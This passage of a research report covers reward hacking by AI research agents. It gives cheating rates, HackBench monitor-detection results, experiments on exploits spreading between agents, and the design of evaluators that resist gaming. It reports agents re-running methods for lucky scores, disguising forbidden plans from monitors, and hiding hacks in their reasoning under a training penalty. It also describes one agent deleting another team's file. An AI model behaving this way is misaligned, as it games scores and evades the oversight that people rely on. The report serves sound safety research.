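The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect the signal they drew from the model was too weak, because they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that scored 0.78 in the search. The test therefore provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. It shows that a high score on two small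 models is weak evidence of a gain on a large one, but a single failed attempt can't show that the agents' methods don't scale.

### How often the August agents cheated

The August 2026 search for safer training methods blocked some of these exploits. Chen and colleagues scored trained models on hidden questions instead of lists of predictions, so the agents could not adjust individual answers to see how the score changed. After each run, a monitor read the full record of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones.

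The review confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, the agent reran the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get it past the monitor, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group.

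An agent that re-runs a method to get a higher score is deliberately causing a regressional Goodhart failure. If the noise in a score follows a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the method's true level. An evaluator can remove the incentive to re-run by recording the average of a method's runs instead of the best one, although an agent could still submit a slightly altered copy as a new method.

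Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported. Cheating therefore did little harm to the study's main results. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its reward could tamper with the scoring or choose its runs more cleverly.

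### Finding an exploit in a long record

The 2.4% figure counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. HackBench, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, tests how well language models find exploits in the records of research agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 or the open model GLM-5.2 and worked on 13 machine-learning tasks, one based on the weak-to-strong problem.

Agents rarely cheated when their instructions clearly prohibited it, and the natural exploits covered only a few kinds. Only 41 of HackBench's 169 records contain natural exploits. The researchers built the other 128 in three steps:

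1. They took the record of a real run, with the agent's commands, its reasoning and the computer's output.
2. GLM-5.2 inserted commands that carried out one kind of exploit.
3. GLM-5.2 then changed any later output that the inserted commands would have affected, so that the record stayed consistent.

Two other models checked every altered record, and people settled their disagreements.

The median record has 264 commands and more than a million characters. The median number of exploit commands per record is one, and their median share of all commands is 0.6%. A few records contain hundreds of exploit commands, which raises the average share to 4.4%.

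Each monitor had to name the exact commands in the exploit. *Precision* is the share of flagged commands that were part of an exploit, and *recall* is the share of exploit commands that the monitor flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If a record contains one exploit command and a monitor flags it along with one unrelated command, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%.

| Monitor | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
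|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

Even the best monitor missed more than a quarter of the exploit commands in an average record. Claude Opus 4.8, which reviewed the suspicious cases in the August study, missed nearly half. Its task in August was easier, because it only had to flag a run and not the exact command, but its 39 cases are still best read as a minimum.

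HackBench may make monitors look better than they are, because Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to find candidates for the natural exploits, and any it overlooked could not enter the benchmark. It may also make monitors look worse, since inserted exploits may be harder to spot than real ones. A cheating agent often writes down what it is doing, as the August agents did.

Every record in HackBench contains an exploit, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms on honest runs. False alarms matter a lot when cheating is rare. If a monitor wrongly flagged 5% of the 1,562 methods in the August study that had no confirmed cheating, someone would have to check 78 false alarms, twice the number of confirmed cases.

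### How exploits spread between agents

Agents in both Anthropic studies could read one another's results and code. Sharing speeds up a search, but it also lets one agent's exploit spread to the others. Even without sharing, if each of 16 agents working separately had a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheated would be 69%.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade programs written to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test by writing a program to fit it.

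Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they saw that sentence, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

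Once an accepted exploit appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents who saw an exploit might have differed in other ways from those who didn't, so Vaid also planted exploits in the record and varied one thing at a time. The share of agents that cheated depended on the model and the number of accepted exploits:

| Model | No exploits (%) | One (%) | Three (%) |
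|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted exploit. But this ordering of the models may not hold elsewhere. Vaid notes that in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied exploits from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

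Rejecting an exploit reduced copying but did not stop it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 exploits, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the exploits in the record cheated.

Vaid interprets the results as social influence, in which agents follow what their group seems to tolerate. The controls suggest a simpler explanation for at least much of the effect. An agent that has a working method and a sign that the system will accept it seems to need little encouragement from a group. Agents copied an accepted exploit in 84 of 84 cases when it came from a teammate, and in 72 of 84 when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. The sentence about acceptance also raised cheating among agents with no teammates. Vaid also considers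 the explanation that the record simply supplies a method.

Early warnings from honest agents could slow the spread of cheating. When one exploit appeared without a label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A teammate's warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. In another experiment, 82% of warned agents cheated when the record already labelled the exploit as accepted, compared with 20% when the exploit had no label.

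Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. No agent cheated on the second problem. Cheating carried over to new problems more often within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted exploit, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a fresh session for each attempt, as the August study did, should therefore reduce the influence of earlier exploits, although agents could still learn exploits from the shared forum.

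No honest program could pass in these experiments. A research search normally offers real ways to improve the score, so exploits may spread more slowly there. Stopping agents from sharing would prevent that spread, but it can also lower the score. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from their sycophancy search, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although they ran each version only once.

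### Whether newer models cheat less

Cheating was common among the models of mid-2026. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and that all five had cheated. The same month, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) described tests of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Strict instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% but raised it in four models.

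The newest models do much better on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

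| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

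This is good evidence that some developers have greatly reduced cheating, but the rates depend heavily on the test. On *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the much older Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had an exploit rate of 0%. By contrast, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a benchmark built to tempt agents, on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

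Fable 5.2 may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. In one of the tempting environments, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. If the pattern is general, though, a model's cheating rate on a recognisable test will understate its rate in ordinary work.

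Even a low rate of cheating matters in a long search. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of experiments, independently each time, a search of 700 experiments like Karpathy's would contain between five and six exploits on average, with a 99.6% chance of at least one. A search that keeps the highest score would favour any exploit that raised the score.

### Designing an evaluator that is harder to exploit

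Designers can avoid some of the worst flaws before a search starts. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects past exploits of agent benchmarks, identifies eight recurring flaws, and turns them into a checklist for designers.

*Isolated scoring* keeps the evaluator and the correct answers in a separate environment, so an agent can't edit its score or read the answers. The April study used isolated scoring, but its agents still learned some of the answers from their scores. This is much harder when the evaluator takes a trained model instead of a list of predictions, as in the August study. The evaluator can also return less information. If it reports only whether a candidate beat the current best, 100 submissions can reveal at most 100 bits. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, searches with this kind of feedback did as well as searches with full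 scores. Isolation doesn't help if the test rewards the wrong thing or the data contains a shortcut.

Read-only tests stop an agent from rewriting the check, as long as the operating system, not just the instructions, enforces the rule. Karpathy's autoresearch tells the agent not to change its evaluation file. But an agent that can read a test can still write a program to fit it, and many of Vaid's agents did. Hidden tests remove the benefit of doing this, because a program that fits only the visible tests will fail the hidden ones. They seem less useful for identifying which agents cheated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model reading the code was very good at this in clear cases, and that hidden tests added little. Vaid recommends labelling a submission as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that other agents don't see a successful exploit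 and copy it.

*Frozen method descriptions* make it harder to invent a justification after seeing the result. In the August study, the system locked each agent's short paper on its method before training began, and a second monitor checked that the code matched it. Any change to the code required new approval. An agent can still rerun an approved method until it scores well by chance, which was the most common form of cheating in that study. The safeguard also relies on the monitors, which some agents tried to mislead with careful wording.

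A separate reviewer can also reject candidates that score well for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues had an agent write benchmarks that other models would find difficult, which it could do trivially by writing impossible tasks. In one run, the version with the lowest solver score so far, 47.4, failed a feasibility check. The search went back to an earlier version and later reached 43.5 with every check passed. But the reviewer was the same model as the agent, so it may have shared some of the agent's blind spots.

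Developers also have to decide how to use a monitor's findings. Vaid cites earlier research in which developers trained agents partly on a monitor's verdict. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept exploiting the tests but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. Using the monitor only after the search, as Chen and colleagues did to detect cheating, avoids rewarding agents for concealment, but other agents may already have built on an exploit by the time anyone finds it.

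## Whether adding measures makes a search harder to fool

An exploit that raises one score may not raise another, so designers often hope a search with several measures will be harder to fool. That depends on whether the measures fail for different reasons and how the search combines them.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose k measures all try to capture the same goal. A candidate's result on measure i is

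Mᵢ = G + S + ξᵢ,

where G is its true value, S is an error that all the measures share, and ξᵢ is an error that affects only measure i. If these errors are unrelated and every ξᵢ has the same variance, the average of the k measures has an error variance of

Var(S) + Var(ξ)/k.

Averaging k measures divides the variance from their independent errors by k, but it doesn't reduce the error they share. For example, if five benchmarks use the same AI judge and the judge overrates long answers, padding an answer raises its score on all five.

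The table returns to the search that picks the best of 100 candidates, where the true values and the errors on a single measure both have a variance of 1. It gives the winner's average true value:

| Measures averaged | All error independent | Half the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.04 |

When half the error is shared, even 100 measures do no better than two independent ones.

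Exploits are different from ordinary noise, because an agent can look for them. Suppose an honest candidate scores 80 on each of five tests. A rival that deserves 60 on each finds a way to get 100 on some of them:

| Tests exploited | Rival's average | Rival's lowest score | Does the honest candidate dominate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| 1 | 68 | 60 | No |
| 2 | 76 | 60 | No |
| 3 | 84 | 60 | No |
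| 5 | 100 | 100 | No |

The rival needs to exploit three tests to win on the average and all five to win on the lowest score. But ranking by the lowest score can rank a good candidate too low because of one unlucky test. Neither rule helps if the exploit raises every score at once, which may happen if it works on a judge that all five tests share.

### How a frontier lets in bad candidates

A candidate can reach the Pareto frontier by exploiting a flaw in only one test, because no other candidate can dominate the one with the best result on any measure, ties aside. Suppose each of five tests has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the search finds, independently of the others. The chance of at least one flaw is 23%, while the chance of at least three is about 0.1%. With 20 tests, the chance of at least one rises to 64%.

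Luck can also put a candidate on the frontier. If five measures of one goal have independent errors, the best of 100 candidates on any single measure has an average true value of 1.77, compared with 2.29 for the candidate with the best average across all five. A system such as AlphaEvolve, which keeps the best program on each metric, would often build on the weaker candidates. Keeping them makes much more sense when the metrics represent different goals than when they repeatedly measure the same one, because the cheapest program may be worth having even if it isn't the most accurate.

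Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that when the score is a weighted sum, AlphaEvolve may find one part it can increase and ignore the others. It suggests lowering that part's weight, which may take two or three trial runs. Designers could also cap each part, so that increasing it past the cap doesn't raise the total score.

### Many benchmarks in one score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, methods that agents developed against a single benchmark carried over unevenly to others. When searches combined three to five benchmarks, the winning methods improved on the held-out benchmark for all ten alignment failures. This suggests that using more benchmarks helps, but Google warns AlphaEvolve users that giving the search a separate score for each benchmark can make it overfit.

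The two findings are compatible because both good results came from combining many measures into one number. Google used a sum and Anthropic used a geometric mean, which gives less credit for exploiting a single benchmark. Neither finding suggests that a search benefits from pursuing each benchmark separately.

The evidence is fairly thin. Google gives no figures. Some of Anthropic's improvement may come from lower noise rather than from covering more kinds of failure, because a score built from several benchmarks presumably uses more test questions than a score from one.

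Even when a search selects on the total score, the agent can use the separate scores to see which benchmark a change helped. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends returning both detailed and aggregate scores. Another Google Cloud page suggests giving AlphaEvolve's language model the sub-scores as information, so that it can reason about trade-offs.

### SAGA's changing objectives

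Anthropic's researchers chose their benchmarks before each search began. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, argue that scientists rarely know all the right objectives in advance. Their system, SAGA, revises the objectives as it goes:

1. A planner proposes objectives, based on the task and the results so far.
2. An implementer turns each objective into a scoring program.
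3. An optimiser searches for candidates that score well. This is the inner loop.
4. An analyser inspects the candidates and reports what is wrong with them, and the planner starts again.

Scientists can work with both the planner and the analyser, comment only on the analysis, or leave everything to the agents.

In one task, designing antibiotics against the bacterium *E. coli*, SAGA first aimed for high potency and low toxicity, with a rule against copying known antibiotics. When the optimiser worked alone with fixed objectives, it raised predicted potency but produced molecules that were much less like drugs. In the fully automatic version, the analyser detected this conflict and found that many top molecules contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planner then added a score for metabolic stability and a filter for druglikeness, and more of the molecules passed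 the scientists' checks.

That improvement is partly circular, because druglikeness was one of the checks and SAGA had begun to optimise for it. The laboratory results are more independent. The team synthesised SAGA's top 28 molecules, and four of them stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to penetrate. Only one of the four showed minimal toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. It is unlike any known antibiotic, but still needs to be more potent. These tests covered only SAGA's own designs, so they don't show whether fixed objectives would have done worse.

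SAGA also designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind PD-L1, a protein that matters in cancer treatment. Of 24 designs tested, three bound it. The usual computer scores for nanobodies share a source of error, because nanobodies' flexible loops make both structure prediction and energy estimates unreliable. Even so, SAGA's combined score separated the three binders from the other designs (p = 0.03), while no single score did so at the 5% level.

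Averaging should achieve this if some of the errors are independent, but three binders is a very small sample. Moving one of them about two places down the ranking would raise p above 0.05. A significant result for the combination and non-significant results for its parts also don't show that the combination is better than its parts.

In other tasks, the added objectives mostly protected qualities that the original objectives had left out. A search for ways to separate butanol from water started with product purity as its only objective, so it did not penalize useless equipment. SAGA added objectives such as process complexity and material efficiency. The resulting designs scored better on capital cost and kept purity close to ideal.

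### Weighting objectives by agreement

*Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) describes a search that keeps many objectives at once and gives more weight to those that agree with the rest. Its agents, all running on GPT-5.2, wrote programs for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. The choice of score matters a lot here because a program that is fast with 100 variables may be very slow with 1,000, and testing large problems takes heavy computation.

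One agent writes new objectives during the search, and the system combines them as follows:

1. Every objective ranks all the programs found so far.
2. For each pair of objectives, the system calculates *Kendall's τ*. This is the share of program pairs that both objectives put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.
3. An objective's weight is its median τ with the other objectives, or zero if that is negative. The weight shrinks by 10% for each round of the objective's age.
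4. A program's final score is the weighted average of its ranks.

Suppose four equally old objectives rank programs 1 to 4:

| Objective | Ranking, best first | Median τ with the others | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| X | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Y | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Z | 4, 3, 2, 1 | −0.67 | 0 |

The rule gives objective Z no influence, which is good if Z contains a mistake. But if W, X and Y all reward the same exploit and Z is the first objective to penalise it, the rule ignores the only one that is right.

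The full search produced 414 programs and 42 objectives. Zhang and colleagues compared its leading program with a tuned version of the starting program on new problems. With 1,810 variables, the median number of steps fell from about 3.1 million to 125,000. With 2,560 variables, the new program needed about 655,000 steps, while the tuned starting program had solved fewer than half the problems after 25 million.

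They then ran further searches to see how much the consensus had contributed. The table gives the largest problem size at which the best program solved more than half of its test problems:

| Objective | New programs | Largest size solved |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 166 | 1,280 |
| Consensus without an agent that reviews the objectives | 166 | 905 |
| One fixed expert objective, first run | 166 | 2,560 |
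| One fixed expert objective, second run | 166 | 640 |
| Three other fixed objectives, four runs | 57 to 62 each | 453 to 905 |

The original consensus search had reached 1,810. Runs with a single well-chosen objective produced both a better and a worse result than this, and the first of them found the fastest program in the study. There were too few runs to say which approach is better on average. The other fixed objectives are a weak comparison because the researchers picked some of them to expose known faults and those runs were shorter.

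The best argument for the consensus comes from a program, design 247. The expert objective predicts performance on large problems from results on smaller ones, and it ranked this program second in the original search. But the system had tested the program only up to 320 variables. The consensus ranked it 172nd because other objectives rewarded results on larger problems. The low rank was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't prove that the program would have failed on larger problems.

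### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

Agreement among measures is strong evidence only if they could have disagreed. Suppose five judges each pick the better of two candidates 70% of the time, and all five pick the same one. If their mistakes are independent, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%. If they always make the same mistakes, the probability is still 70%. If the two cases were equally likely before the judges chose, it is about 74%.

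The 42 objectives in the 3-SAT study were probably closer to the second case than one would expect from their number. The same language model wrote the new ones, and the consensus ranking correlated at 0.96 with the original expert objective. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an informative majority from "an echo chamber of redundant proxies". Their reviewing agent can override the weights, but it runs on the same model and may miss the same problems.

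An agent that judges the objectives needs an objective of its own, and Zhang and colleagues point out that optimising against a higher-level objective moves the problem up a level. In earlier experiments with fewer restrictions, their agents drifted from the goal, edited evaluation scripts and picked out favourable results. The final system limits what each agent can change, and the researchers chose the problem-size test themselves.

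SAGA's fully automatic version doesn't need anyone to approve a new objective, though experts later confirmed that the metabolic-stability score was correct. In a search for new magnets, where scientists commented on the analysis, SAGA proposed an index that directly penalises rare-earth elements. Du and colleagues think it may be better than the supply-risk measure the scientists had specified. The change seems reasonable, but an agent with the same freedom could replace a hard goal with an easier one, and the new scores would look like progress. People could reduce this risk by letting agents add objectives freely but requiring approval before they remove or loosen one.

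### Why some measures should stay out of the search

A measure can lose its value once the search optimizes for it, as happened at Google. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch models taking shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too.

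*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes details from Google's full safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

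Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without the reasoning visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run, and the 26% figure is based on signs of hacking rather than confirmed cases. It still shows how adding a measure to the score can make a search harder to supervise. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

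A search can damage any goal that its score ignores, so keeping a measure out of the search is also risky. Designers can avoid choosing between the two risks by using two measures of each important goal, one in the search and one kept out of it. For the recipes, the safe-response rate could be part of the score or a limit, while longer conversations on different topics are used only to test the winning recipe. The second measure needs to differ in more than its questions, since some of the exploits in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study also worked on test data from another source.

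A held-out measure often takes too much time or too many resources to run on every candidate. Google Cloud notes that many AlphaEvolve projects guide the search with a measurement that needs few resources, then confirm the best candidates with one that needs more.

### How held-out measures wear out

A held-out measure stops being held out once people use it to select candidates. Suppose a bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing the final check, and a team repeats the search whenever the winner fails. If every search produces a bad winner, the chance that one passes within ten attempts is about 40%. Although the agents never see the check, the team selects on it by repeating the search until a winner passes.

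The objection is correct, but the damage depends on how often people use the measure. The bound that Bertran and colleagues used for repeated validation gives a rough idea. Ten yes-or-no decisions can lead to at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different outcomes. With 5,000 test items and 95% confidence, the possible error from luck is:

| Yes-or-no decisions based on the held-out results | Margin of error (points) |
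|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 8.5 |

A held-out measure therefore remains useful after people consult it ten times, but it may need replacing after it guides hundreds of decisions. Seeing its exact scores can make it unreliable sooner. The bound accounts only for luck in the choice of test items, so it offers no protection if the held-out measure shares a flaw with the score.

A measure becomes less reliable with repeated use. Teams can slow this by deciding in advance how many times they will use the measure, recording every use and reporting the failures. They can also keep one test for choosing between finalists and another for the final report, as Anthropic did with its held-out benchmarks and audits.
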